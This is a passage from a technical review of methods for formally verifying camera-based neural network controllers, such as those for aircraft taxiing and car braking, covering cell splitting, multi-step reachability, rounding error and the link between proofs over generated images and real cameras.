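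Images barely change across a small cell, so linear approximations fit the networks well, and most of the remaining error comes from treating state and action as separate ranges. Shrinking the cells further doesn't remove that error. Across a large cell, the networks are too nonlinear for linear approximations to fit well. A modeller with large undecided cells should therefore work on the image side first, by splitting cells or tightening the bounds on the networks. These measurements come from a decoder without latent variables. With a generator that has a wide latent box, the networks would probably account for a larger share of the error even on small cells.

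### Splitting a cell

A cell can remain undecided for two reasons, and each calls for a different way of splitting the cell. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states. For example, one cell in Cai and colleagues' braking grid covers distances from 39.6 to 40.2 m and speeds from 24.9 to 25.2 m/s. A car that brakes fully from the start needs about 39.7 m to stop from the lower speed and 40.7 m from the upper one, so it can stop in time from some states in the cell but not from others. No verifier can label the whole cell safe, however tight its bounds. A loose cell is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but the computed bounds are too wide to show it.

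When simulation finds a crash in a mixed cell, Akinwande and colleagues mark the whole cell unsafe instead of cutting it. This gives up some safe states but never labels an unsafe state safe. Geng and colleagues try to separate the safe states from the unsafe ones. They first simulate 1,000 runs and fit a Gaussian process to the safety margins. This statistical model predicts the margin at untested points, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. If the predicted margin changes sign inside an undecided cell, they treat the cell as mixed and cut it along the variable in which the prediction varies most. They also use the model to choose which cells to try first and which to cut without calling the verifier. They never use it to certify a cell, so a poor prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

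For loose cells, a rule from earlier work on single networks multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to each input by the cell's width in that input, then cuts the input with the largest product. The rule goes wrong when the controller sees only a camera image. In Geng and colleagues' harder braking problem, the strength of the brake ranges from 8 to 10 m/s² and the deceleration with the brake off from 0.3 to 0.55 m/s². Neither affects the current image, so the gradient of the current action with respect to either is zero, and the rule never cuts them. But they do affect later images and actions, because after half a second of full braking the car with the strongest deceleration is already about 22 cm further from the obstacle than the one with the weakest.

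Their own rule, action-guided splitting, looks at the whole run. For each variable $j$, it cuts the cell in half along that variable, simulates one run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the two runs' actions:

$$S_j = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left| C(g(s_t^{(1)})) - C(g(s_t^{(2)})) \right|$$

It then cuts the variable with the largest score. The score needs only two simulated runs per variable, and it picks up variables that affect the camera image only after a delay. It is still a guess about where the bounds are loose, because two runs from the centres do not directly measure the error of the linear relaxation.

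The next table shows the share of starting states still undecided after 800 seconds on the two problems with four state variables. All five rules used the same verifier and the same ordering of cells.

| Variable to cut | Cart and pole | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 21.88% | 80.55% |
| The widest | 17.94% | 76.39% |
| The one in which the predicted margin varies most | 63.36% | 60.96% |
| The one with the largest gradient times width | 86.11% | 83.25% |
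| Action-guided | 8.18% | 55.55% |

On the cart and pole, the fairer measure of the gain from Geng and colleagues' rule is the drop from 17.94%, when the widest variable is cut, to 8.18%, which is still large. They highlight the drop from 21.88%, but that baseline is weak because it cuts all four variables at once, making 16 new cells at each cut. The cart's speed explains much of the gain. Whether the pole stays up hardly depends on the speed, so the rule based on the predicted margin made only 6% of its cuts on that variable. But the speed affects where the cart appears in later images, and the action-guided rule made 34% of its cuts on the speed.

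The choice of splitting rule matters much less on the problems with two state variables. Action-guided splitting ties with the best rule on the pendulum, and on hill climbing it takes slightly longer than cutting both variables to certify 90% of the starting states.

The braking result is poor under every rule. The action-guided rule made 53% of its cuts on the two decelerations that the camera can't show, and it left more than half of the starting states undecided. Every run stopped at 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, so a longer run would presumably decide more. But the test problem is already simple, with a decoder that has no latent variables, a small grey image and only four state variables, and the number of cells can grow by a factor of 16 each time the grid is made twice as fine.

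With latent variables, the modeller can also cut the latent box, but this helps less than cutting states. Cutting a loose cell's latent box tightens the bounds on each piece, and Katz and colleagues' search does this inside every query. In a mixed cell, however, only cutting the states can separate the safe starts from the unsafe ones, because the vehicle does not choose the light. If one latent value in the box leads to a crash from some state, that state counts as unsafe in the proof, even if it is safe under all the others.

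## Following the closed loop over many steps

A range of steering angles for one cell covers one pass through the loop. The taxiing aircraft makes 16 steering decisions in 16 seconds, and the braking car may need up to 238 steps to stop. A proof therefore has to combine thousands of one-step results into statements about whole runs. The published methods differ mainly in how much information they discard between steps.

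### A graph of cells

Katz and colleagues analyse the networks only once for each of their 16,384 cells. They put the cell's limits and its range of steering angles into the equations of motion to get a box that contains every possible state one second later. Every cell that this box touches counts as a successor of the original cell.

If the perception network makes no errors, the cell with positions from 2.06 to 2.23 m and headings from 0° to 0.47° leads to steering angles between −1.86° and −1.53°. One second later, the heading lies between −1.86° and −1.06° and the position between 1.99 and 2.21 m. That box overlaps two heading intervals and two position intervals of the grid, so the cell has four successors. The box is larger with the real network and a range of latent values, which is why the example cell that Cai and colleagues use has 18 successors.

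The generator, the controller and the equations of motion are the same at every step, so the successor lists never change. The rest of the analysis is a graph search, which takes very little computing.

Write $N(c)$ for the successors of cell $c$, and $U$ for the unsafe region. One recursion finds the cells from which the aircraft might reach danger:

$$D_0 = \{c : c \cap U \neq \varnothing\}, \qquad D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{c : N(c) \cap D_k \neq \varnothing\}$$

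The search starts with the cells that overlap the unsafe region, adds every cell with a successor in the set, and repeats. It must stop because the set can only grow and the grid is finite. In the surrogate system, an aircraft that starts in any cell outside the final set stays safe however long it taxis.

The other recursion follows a set of starting cells $R_0$ forward:

$$R_{t+1} = \bigcup_{c \in R_t} N(c)$$

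If $R_{t+1}$ equals $R_t$ at some point, the aircraft can never leave that set, so this recursion can also settle the infinite future.

Katz and colleagues apply the forward recursion to an aircraft that starts anywhere within 10 m of the centreline, with a heading error of up to 10°. The set of reachable cells shrinks towards the centreline and stops changing after 16 s. When Cai and colleagues re-ran the method as a baseline, convergence took 22 s. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) reprints the original plot with a caption that gives 20 s. These differences are probably unimportant, because a set counts as converged only when no cell changes, so slightly different bounds on the networks or the motion can shift the time by several seconds. The final set in Cai and colleagues' re-run has 661 cells, about 4% of the grid.

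The backward recursion applies to the property that the aircraft stays on the runway. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues re-ran the recursion at the same steering rate and could verify 90% of the state space. The guarantee holds from any position on the runway, as long as the heading error is small enough.

### One-step and multi-step error

Cai and colleagues divide the excess in these computed sets into one-step error and multi-step error. One-step error is the gap between the box computed for a cell and the states that the cell can reach in one step. It comes mostly from treating state and action as separate ranges. Multi-step error comes from rounding. After each step, the method replaces the box with all the cells it touches, and the next step starts from those entire cells, including the parts outside the box.

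How much this rounding matters depends on the controller. In taxiing, its effect fades quickly. By a rough calculation from the steering rule, assuming perfect estimates, each steering decision shrinks a deviation from the centreline by about 23%, so excess that the rounding added ten decisions ago has dropped to about 7% of its original size.

Cai and colleagues made the problem harder in two ways. When they doubled the cells' width and height, the baseline could no longer prove, from 3 s on, that the aircraft stays on the runway. When they trained the image network for fewer episodes, so that the aircraft returned to the centreline more slowly, the baseline failed at 15 s.

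### A parked car that moves at 12 m/s

For braking, Cai and colleagues use a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each covering 0.6 m of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed, with steps of 0.05 s. The cell with the slowest cars at the greatest distance covers 59.4 to 60 m and 0 to 0.3 m/s. A real car that starts there coasts to a halt within three steps, rolling at most 2.6 cm, even if the controller never brakes.

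In the computation, the fastest car in the cell rolls 1.5 cm in the first step, so the lower edge of the box moves from 59.4 m to 59.385 m and enters the neighbouring cell. Rounding adds that whole cell, which extends the box down to 58.8 m. The next step moves the edge another 1.5 cm and adds the next cell. The computed front therefore advances 0.6 m every 0.05 s, or 12 m/s, and reaches the obstacle after about five seconds.

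Coasting never stops the imaginary car, even though it takes 0.13 m/s off the car's speed in every step. A drop from 0.3 to 0.17 m/s stays inside the lowest speed cell, so rounding restores the top speed to 0.3 m/s. To get out of a speed cell in one step, the car has to lose 0.3 m/s in 0.05 s, a deceleration of 6 m/s², which takes a braking command of at least 0.64. In general, rounding cancels any improvement smaller than a cell and enlarges any deterioration to a full cell.

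Rounding distance affects faster cars less. At 10 m/s a car covers 0.5 m in a step, so rounding to 0.6 m exaggerates the movement only slightly. But every run has to end with a slow car, and in the computation a slow car never stops unless the controller brakes hard. Cai and colleagues found that no cell could be proved safe by rounding after each step, not even the one with a nearly stopped car at 60 m.

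### Composition and unrolling

Composition, which bounds the networks and the equations of motion together, is their remedy for one-step error. For multi-step error they use unrolling. Write $F(s,z) = f(s, C(g(s,z)))$ for one full pass through the loop. The verifier then bounds several passes as one large network,

$$s_{t+m} = F(\dots F(F(s_t, z_t), z_{t+1}) \dots, z_{t+m-1})$$

and the method rounds to cells only once every $m$ steps.

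The unrolled network needs new latent values for each step, so with $n$ state variables and $k$ latent variables it has $n + mk$ inputs for $m$ steps. Taxiing needs 4 inputs for one step and 6 for two. Braking, which has four latent variables, needs 6, 10 and 14 inputs for one, two and three steps. Unrolling a whole braking run of 238 steps would take 954 inputs and 238 copies of the generator and the controller.

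A vehicle can also enter the unsafe region between two roundings. The backward search therefore has to start with the cells that overlap the unsafe region and those that can enter it in 1 to $m-1$ steps, and then move back $m$ steps at a time.

Composition and two-step unrolling both help on the taxiing problem. Starting from one example cell, the aircraft can be in 55 cells after two steps according to the baseline, 40 with composition, and 25 with composition and two-step unrolling. The converged sets have 661, 383 and 240 cells, respectively. Cai and colleagues correctly describe the baseline set as 175% larger than theirs, but the paper's conclusion misstates this as a 175% reduction, when the reduction is 64%. The two-step set takes longer to converge, 26 s instead of 22 s, but is smaller throughout. The two-step method also proves that the aircraft stays on the runway in both of the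 harder variants, while composition alone succeeds with the slower controller and fails with the coarser grid.

Analysing all the taxiing cells took 51 hours for one step and 3,955 hours for two, and Cai and colleagues did not attempt three. These runs use exact star sets, and every star that leaves the first pass may split again in the second. The braking runs use linear relaxation, and their running time grows more slowly. With the convolutional networks, they took 125 hours for one step, 169 for two and 374 for three.

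In the grey braking problem at 20 decisions per second, 5,000 simulated runs per cell produced at least one crash in 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. One-step proofs covered no cells, two-step proofs covered 384, and three-step proofs covered 2,669. After three steps, 3,868 cells still had neither a proof nor a simulated crash.

Cai and colleagues then lowered the control rate to 10 and 5 decisions per second. This makes the car slightly less safe, but the verifier gets further because the roundings are further apart. The table in their appendix appears to swap the labels for 5 Hz and 20 Hz. As printed, the counts 0, 384 and 2,669 belong to 5 Hz, but the main text gives them for 20 Hz, and only the corrected labels agree with its statement that a lower rate causes more crashes. With the labels corrected, the results can be sorted by the time between roundings:

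| Time between roundings | How it arises | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz, one step | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 Hz, two steps | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 Hz, one step | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz, three steps | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 Hz, two steps | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 Hz, one step | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 Hz, three steps | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 Hz, two steps | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 Hz, three steps | 6,035 |

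The number of proved cells depends almost entirely on the time between roundings, whether that time comes from unrolling or from a slower controller. The size of the speed cells explains part of this pattern. A coasting car loses 0.3 m/s in 0.12 s, so when roundings are at least 0.15 s apart, the computed car always slows down by at least one cell between them, whatever the controller does.

This is a reason to be careful with the high percentages of resolved cells at low control rates. Only 3.5% of the cells remain unresolved at 5 Hz, compared with 38.7% at 20 Hz, but the controller being verified is worse. Choosing the control rate to get a better certificate would therefore give up some safety.

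### Steering in continuous time

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found the same pattern in taxiing. With the grid fixed, they could verify 90% of the state space with one steering decision per second, 89% with two, 76% with ten and none of it with a hundred.

Rounding explains these numbers fairly well. The computed heading improves only if it changes by at least one cell, 0.47°, between decisions. This takes a steering angle of about half a degree at 1 Hz and about 4.7° at 10 Hz. An aircraft pointing straight down the runway gets 4.7° of steering only if it is more than 6.3 m from the centreline. At 100 Hz the change would take 39°, but the steering rule never gives more than about 21° on this grid. In the 100 Hz computation, an aircraft that starts with an outward heading therefore never turns back, and rounding its position can carry it sideways at 17 m/s, although it rolls at only 5 m/s.

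Their answer is to treat the steering as continuous. They replace the generator and controller by a simple model in each cell, as follows:

1. They simulate short runs from random points in the cell and draw a region around the start and end points, with some margin.
2. They fit a linear function from state to steering angle on that region.
3. They measure how far the networks' steering angle departs from the linear function in either direction, and add that range as an uncertainty.
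4. A program for analysing differential equations, CORA, computes all the states that the aircraft can reach during one time step. If any lie outside the region, they enlarge it and start again.

Because the controller now acts throughout the time step, the time between roundings no longer has to match the time between steering decisions. The method verified 84% of the state space. From starting positions within 9 m of the centreline, the reachable set converged to a small area near the middle. With a fixed rate, the set grew uncontrollably as that rate increased.

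The weak point is the uncertainty range, which has to cover the networks' behaviour at every state in the region. Regression on samples doesn't guarantee that. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to prove it with two network verifiers, but for around 80% of the cells the verifiers could neither prove nor refute the range, even with up to 12 hours per query for one of them. Most of the queries that finished proved the range, and a few found counterexamples about 5% outside it. After every range was widened by 10%, the verifiable share was 83%. These figures are encouraging, but for most cells they rest on sampling, so they are not proofs about the surrogate system in the same sense as the results for fixed rates.

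A proof for continuous steering also doesn't strictly cover a controller that acts 20 times a second. A fast enough controller should behave much like continuous steering, but extending the proof to it would require a bound on the difference. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that real systems run at a finite rate that fluctuates.

### Boxes without a grid

A verifier can also avoid rounding by carrying each cell's own box from step to step without returning to the grid. Geng and colleagues compute reachable sets this way, as do Akinwande and colleagues in the forward part of their procedure for braking. For the nearly stopped car at 60 m, the box moves down by 2.6 cm and its top speed reaches zero in the third step, which completes the proof for that cell.

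But a box discards the relationship between the state variables. Taxiing shows how much this can cost. With perfect estimates, and with $p$ in metres and $\theta$ in degrees, one steering decision changes a small deviation according to

$$p' = 0.969\,p + 0.069\,\theta, \qquad \theta' = -0.74\,p + 0.56\,\theta$$

After 16 decisions, every real aircraft that started in a set the size of one cell around the centreline is within half a centimetre of the centre. If the verifier computes a new box after every decision, the box by then extends 29 cm to either side and keeps growing by about 7% per decision, even with no error within each step. It grows because it always includes an aircraft at the far left that also points left, although the controller has already turned any real aircraft on the left back towards the centre.

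A union of grid cells can follow the shape of a slanted set, which a single box can't. This is presumably why the cell graph does so well on taxiing despite the rounding. For braking, keeping the shape of the set helps little over a step of 0.05 s, while the rounding loses a lot of precision.

To keep the relationships over many steps without a grid, the verifier has to treat the steps together. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this for controllers that receive the exact state. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, unrolls the whole run into one graph that contains the controller and the equations of motion for every step, then propagates linear bounds through the graph.

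Standard verifiers have straight-line bounds only for a fixed list of operations, so the equations of motion need some preparation. CLIPPER encloses a curved function between two surfaces made of flat pieces, then replaces each surface with a single plane. For example, when $x$ is between −1 and 1, $x^2$ lies between $|x| - 0.25$ and $|x|$. The flat lines that enclose both surfaces are −0.25 and 1, a gap of 1.25. If the algorithm splits the range at zero, it can use the lines $x - 0.25$ and $x$ on the right half, which reduces the gap to 0.25.

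CLIPPER can make such cuts at any step of the run. For example, it might split the runs by whether the heading at step 5 is positive or negative. Both cases are still tied to the same starting states. By contrast, the cell graph keeps no record of where an aircraft came from when it enters a cell at step 5.

### The 2026 procedure for braking

Akinwande and colleagues extend this line of work to cameras in their procedure for the braking problem. They keep the grid of 100 by 100 cells for the starting states and try several analyses on each cell:

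- **Falsification** simulates thousands of runs from the cell with random latent values. A run that hits the obstacle, once confirmed in higher-precision arithmetic, marks the whole cell as unsafe.
- **Forward analysis** carries a box from the cell through the loop. The cell is safe if the highest possible speed falls to zero before the lowest possible distance does. If not, the procedure adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds and cuts the cell into up to 36 pieces (144 for three stubborn cells), all of which have to pass.
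- **Symbolic analysis** unrolls several steps and bounds them together, as Cai and colleagues do.
- **Backward analysis** computes an over-approximation of the states from which the car can still reach the obstacle in the remaining time. The cell is safe if the forward box at some step misses this set.

The table shows which analysis decided each cell. The grey problem uses the generator released by Cai and colleagues. The RGB problem uses a convolutional perception network and a world model whose only latent variable is the sun's height.

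| Outcome | Grey | RGB |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, by falsification | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Safe, by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Safe, after adjusting bounds and cutting | 551 | 156 |
| Safe, by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Safe, by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |

The procedure resolved every grey cell, including the 3,868 that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved. Nearly all of those were safe, so the earlier failures came from loose bounds, not from the controller.

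The controller is close to the physical limit. By a rough count from the stopping distances, about 3,300 cells contain at least one state from which even full braking from the start comes too late, and the 3,464 unsafe cells are only about 160 more. This is weaker evidence about perception than it might seem, because the grey generator's latent box allows almost no variation in the images.

A plausible reason for the success of backward analysis is that it starts next to the obstacle, where the range of distances is short and the bounds on the braking are tight. In a forward analysis, a box might cover distances from 5 to 10 m. The verifier then has to combine the nearest car with the weakest braking computed anywhere in the box, which may be the braking of the car at 10 m. That makes the next box longer, and the problem gets worse with each step.

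The counts don't show how often forward analysis failed, because all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved are counted under backward analysis. Some of these cells should be very easy, such as the nearly stopped car at 60 m, which a forward box proves safe in three steps. The printed algorithm tries forward analysis first, so the runs probably used a different order for some cells.

More surprisingly, symbolic analysis decided only three cells, although unrolling had been decisive for Cai and colleagues. Akinwande and colleagues say they do not yet know why. One likely reason is that most of the earlier gain came from rounding to the grid less often, as the table of times between roundings suggests, and a procedure that never rounds already has that benefit. Unrolling can then help only by tracking how variables relate across steps, which seems to matter little in braking. It would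 matter more in taxiing, but Akinwande and colleagues ran their procedure only on braking.

The grey problem took 1,043 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours, or about six weeks on a single GPU. The cells that Cai and colleagues had already proved took less than 10 hours. The first 80% of the grid took 160 hours and the last 20% took 880, so most of the computing time went to cells close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Cai and colleagues spent 374 hours on their three-step analysis. The two totals are hard to compare because Cai and colleagues did not specify their hardware and, according to their appendix, analyzed a 10 Hz controller.

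### Colour images and attention

On the RGB problem, the procedure resolved 82% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 remaining cells. They estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, or five months on one H100, if compute time follows the same pattern as in the grey problem. This partial result covers more than the complete grey one in one respect, because its latent box spans every height of the sun.

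However, the result is for a different system from the one Cai and colleagues released. Akinwande and colleagues replaced both the generator and the perception network because the released versions use self-attention. They report that the verification problem with the released colour generator doesn't fit in an H100's memory.

Attention is hard to verify for several reasons. The first attention layer in the released perception network works on a grid of 16 by 16 positions. If it compares every position with every other, it computes 65,536 weights, each of which depends on features at two positions. The layer then converts the weights into proportions by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, and multiplies the proportions by the features. A verifier's bounds on these steps are loose, especially on the products, because both factors vary. In a closed loop, this looseness also carries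 over from one step to the next, because a wider range of distance estimates gives a wider range of braking commands, then a wider box of states, and then a wider set of images for the attention layer at the next step.

Cai and colleagues analyzed the attention networks at a control rate of 10 Hz. With three steps, they proved 5,707 cells safe and left 7.8% unresolved, nearly as good as the result for the convolutional networks at that rate. But the analysis took 3,609 hours, almost ten times as long as for the convolutional networks. Nobody has reported a result for the attention networks at the original 20 Hz.

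The attention network of the released size estimates distance more than twice as accurately as the convolutional network that would replace it. A designer who picks the convolutional network because it is easier to verify therefore gets a proof about a car that judges distance less accurately.

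## What a proof over generated images says about the real camera

A finished proof covers the surrogate system, in which the generator $g$ has replaced the camera $P$. Its conclusion carries over to the real vehicle if three premises hold. They are easiest to state for the cell graph. Write $A_c$ for the range of actions that the verifier computed for cell $c$ and the whole latent box, $N(c)$ for the successors of $c$, and $R_t$ for the cells that the surrogate can be in after $t$ steps. The real vehicle starts in $R_0$, and the premises are:

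1. The computation is sound. From any state in $c$, any action in $A_c$ leads to a state in $N(c)$, and $R_{t+1}$ contains $N(c)$ for every $c$ in $R_t$.
2. The equations of motion are right. A real vehicle in state $s$ that takes action $u$ moves to $f(s,u)$.
3. For every state $s$ in a reachable cell $c$, and for all surroundings $e$ that the claim should cover, the action on the real image lies in the computed range: $C(P(s,e)) \in A_c$.

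The real vehicle is then in $R_t$ after $t$ steps, for every $t$. It starts in $R_0$. If it is in some cell $c$ of $R_t$, its action lies in $A_c$ by the third premise, and its next state is $f(s_t,u_t)$ by the second. By the first premise, that state lies in $N(c)$, and so in $R_{t+1}$. If no $R_t$ intersects the unsafe region, the real vehicle never enters it.

The verifier establishes the first premise, barring software faults and rounding errors. The second is an ordinary engineering question, but the test problems barely address it. Akinwande and colleagues define the loop with a bounded disturbance in the motion, but they set it to zero for both taxiing and braking. Weather complicates matters because it affects the road as well as the image. The model car needs 39 m to stop from 25 m/s under full braking. If rain cut its deceleration from 7.93 to 5 m/s², it would need 62 m, and adding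 rainy images to the latent box would not account for the longer distance.

Methods that bound the networks and the motion together give tighter proofs because they don't pair every state in a cell with every action in the range, but they need a stronger third premise. The real action has to match one that the controller takes on a generated image of the same state, so that $C(P(s,e)) = C(g(s,z))$ for some $z$ in the latent box. Every real run is then also a run of the surrogate, so any sound method covers it. The cell graph can tolerate some camera error within the 0.33° by which steering angles differ in one taxiing cell, but a composed proof can't.

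### Matching actions instead of images

The third premise would hold if every real image belonged to the image set $g(s,Z)$. This is almost never exactly true, but the premise requires much less, because a large region of pixel space can produce steering angles inside a given interval.

The two-pixel controller from earlier computes $u = x_1 - x_2$, and its true range over the generated images is −0.2 to 0.2. The generator's pixels never exceed 0.7, so it cannot reproduce a photograph with both pixels at 0.9. The controller's action on that photograph is still zero, well inside the range, so the photograph does not invalidate the proof.

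Suppose an engineer retrains the controller and it now computes $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Its actions on the generated images again range from −0.2 to 0.2, but its action on the photograph is 0.8. The third premise, which was true of the old controller, is now false, although neither the camera nor the generator has changed. The engineer therefore has to repeat both the verification and the comparison with real images after any retraining. A stored set of labelled photographs makes the comparison easy to repeat.

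The nearest-image check of Katz and colleagues is only indirect evidence for the third premise because it compares images, not actions. It also used the same images the generator was trained on. For each image $o_i$, taken at state $s_i$, they used a verifier to compute $d_i = \min_{z \in Z} \|g(s_i,z) - o_i\|_2$ over the whole latent box $Z$, rather than over a random sample of it. The share of images with $d_i$ below a chosen limit is the generator's recall at that limit. Akinwande and colleagues later found that the same generator, with its latent variables set to zero, had a root-mean-square error of 0.041 per pixel, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.46.

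The premise could be checked directly by running the controller on a real image from a known state and seeing whether its action falls within the range for that state's cell. Katz and colleagues did not report this check. A single action outside the range would refute the premise, but passing the check any number of times would not prove that the premise holds for every state and condition.

### Widening the range by a measured error

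If the real action sometimes falls slightly outside $A_c$, the modeller can widen every range by a margin $\eta$:

$$A_c^{\eta} = [\min A_c - \eta,\; \max A_c + \eta]$$

The third premise then requires only that the real action is never more than $\eta$ outside the original range, and the induction still works. A composed proof can allow for the same error by adding an action error between $-\eta$ and $\eta$ as an extra input at each step.

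Allowing for the measured error gives each cell more successors. Suppose that the largest measured error is 0.37°, the error that misjudging position by half a metre causes in taxiing. With otherwise perfect estimates, the example cell at 2.06 to 2.23 m from the centreline then has eight successors instead of four, because its next heading ranges from −2.23° to −0.69° instead of −1.86° to −1.06°. An aircraft that points slightly outward also has to be about 1.1 m from the centreline, instead of 0.6 m, before the computation can guarantee that it turns back by the next decision. More cells near the edge of the runway would stay unresolved, and the set in which the aircraft settles would grow.

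The largest error measured in 1,000 photographs is also not a bound, because the camera can usually cause a larger one. If the modeller uses a single margin for the whole grid, large errors in one region near the runway's edge loosen the proven bounds everywhere. Separate margins for separate regions would avoid this, but each region would then need enough photographs of its own.

### Allowing rare failures

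The other way to relax the third premise is to let it fail occasionally. If the action falls outside its range with probability at most $p$ at each step, the union bound limits the chance of any failure during $T$ steps:

$$\Pr(\text{some action falls outside its range}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Pr(u_t \notin A_{c_t}) \;\le\; Tp$$

With $p = 0.001$, at least 98.4% of taxiing runs stay inside the computed sets for all 16 steering decisions. For the braking problem, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 76.2% over the full time limit of 238 steps. A car that brakes fully from 20 m/s stops after 51 steps, for which the bound is 94.9%.

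The union bound holds whether or not failures are independent. If they were independent, the chance of getting through 238 steps without a failure would be 78.8%, only slightly better than the bound. The chance would be much higher if failures came in streaks, which seems likely for images taken a twentieth of a second apart. If they came in streaks of ten, a failure rate of 0.001 per image would affect about 2.4% of braking runs.

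A failure of the premise does not necessarily cause a crash. If a bad steering angle leaves the taxiing aircraft in a cell that the backward search labels safe, the induction can restart from there.

The probability at step $t$ must be taken over the states and surroundings that the real vehicle meets at that step when this controller drives it from its real starting distribution. A uniform sample over the grid can understate the failure rate. Suppose the premise fails throughout 16 of the 16,384 taxiing cells and nowhere else. A uniform sample then gives a failure rate of about 0.1%. But taxiing aircraft settle into a set of 661 cells. If the 16 bad cells are among them, the premise fails at 2.4% of decisions for an aircraft that spreads its time evenly over that set, and the guarantee over 16 decisions drops to about 61%.

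Images recorded under another controller also come from the wrong distribution of states. Akinwande and colleagues recorded their colour braking images while the braking controller received the exact distance, so the car did not react to perception errors. The recorded states are probably closer to the right distribution than a uniform sample, but they may rarely include the states a car reaches when it misreads an image and brakes late.

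The evidence needed also grows quickly as the required failure rate falls. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.001 takes about 3,000 independent images with no failures. To guarantee 99% of braking runs, the rate would have to be about 0.00004, which takes about 71,000 images. Successive frames from one run aren't independent, so the number of frames overstates the evidence.

### Comparing whole runs

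A modeller can avoid the sum over steps by treating each run as one sample. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, do this for a generator without latent variables. They draw $k$ starting states, run the original system and the surrogate from each, and record the largest gap between the two paths:

$$\delta = \max_{t=0,\dots,T} \|s_t - \hat s_t\|_1$$

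They sort the $k$ gaps and take the one at position $\lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as a margin $\Delta$. By a standard result called conformal prediction, a new run from the same starting distribution has a gap of at most $\Delta$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.05$ this takes at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the margin is the largest gap. If the surrogate's reachable sets at the final step, widened by $\Delta$, lie in the goal region, the original system reaches the goal with probability at least 95%.

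The table shows the margins for 20-step runs and the share of truly successful cells the method could certify. The last two columns are for the generator without latent variables.

| Test problem | Margin, GAN | Margin, no latent variables | Certified without the margin | Certified with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 1.472 | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| Hill climbing | 0.054 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
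| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

Geng and colleagues attribute the collapse on the cart and pole to its sensitivity to small errors. The small goal region also explains a lot. The pole has to stay within 12° (0.209 radians) of upright, and a margin of 0.093 leaves only 0.116. For both the pole and the pendulum, the GAN's margins are wider than the entire allowance, so no cell could pass. Some of this is avoidable, since the gap adds position errors to angle errors and the method then applies the total to each variable separately. A margin for each variable would probably be smaller.

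The 95% guarantee is an average over the starting distribution. On the cart and pole, with 3,600 starting cells, the failing 5% of runs could include every run from 180 cells, so the method doesn't give a 95% guarantee for each certified cell. Geng and colleagues also widen only the final set, which is enough to prove that the system reaches a goal at the last step. Proving a property such as staying on the runway would require widening the set at every step.

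Their table and text disagree about the hill climbing results for the GAN before any margin is added. In the table, the verifier has a recall of 100% and never identifies a failing cell. Read like the rest of the table, this means that it certified every cell, although a third of them fail in the original system. According to the text, it rejected every cell. If the table is right, this is a clear example of a proof about generated images that is false for the original system.

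Evidence from whole runs can bound the crash rate without a verifier. After 299 independent runs with no crash, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs crash. The proof adds more when the evidence consists of still images. An engineer can tow an aircraft to 9 m off centre, point it at the grass, take a photograph and check the network's steering angle without letting it drive. Such photographs also remain useful when the controller or the starting distribution changes. But they don't come from the closed loop's distribution, so they support the per-step probability only if somebody works out how often real runs visit each region.

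### Sampling the starting states

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* treats the starting state as random and the surroundings as adversarial. The reasoning is that developers can sample starting states from driving data, but nobody knows how to sample all the conditions that affect the camera.

The proof for one starting state assumes that a generated image always lies within $\varepsilon$ of the real one. The induction above then applies if the action range is replaced by the set of all images within $\varepsilon$ of a generated one. This margin does not depend on the controller, so it would still hold after retraining, but it is looser. In the two-pixel example, an error of 0.05 in each pixel widens the action range by 0.1 on either side, because the proof must cover the case where one pixel is too bright and the other too dark.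 Real camera errors may seldom have that pattern.

The verifier starts from single sampled states instead of cells. It follows each one for $K$ steps under every latent value. If $N$ independent starting states come from a distribution $D$ and the verifier certifies $V$ of them, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample,

$$\Pr_{s \sim D}(\text{safe for } K \text{ steps}) \;\ge\; \frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

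The researchers used 2,000 states and $\delta = 0.05$, which makes the subtracted term 3.0 percentage points. If the verifier certifies 1,800 states, for example, at least 87.0% of starts are safe. If it certifies all 2,000, the formula gives 97.0%, while an exact binomial calculation would give 99.85%, so the reported bounds could be tighter without further verification.

The single reported number therefore combines three kinds of claim. Each certified start is proved safe for the surrogate under every sequence of latent values. The share of safe starts is a statistical claim that applies only to the distribution the starts were sampled from, and the match between the generator and the real camera is assumed.

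| System | Images | Training images | Safety limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing in X-Plane | 8 × 16, simulated | 20,000 | 12.5 m from the centreline |
| Lane following in CARLA | 8 × 16, simulated | 20,000 | 1 m from the lane centre |
| One-tenth-scale car in a model town | 8 × 16, photographs | 400, added to the CARLA data | 1 m from the lane centre |
| Drone in the AirSim simulator | 64 × 64, simulated | 20,000 | Height from 0.2 to 15 m; roll and pitch up to 1.2 rad |

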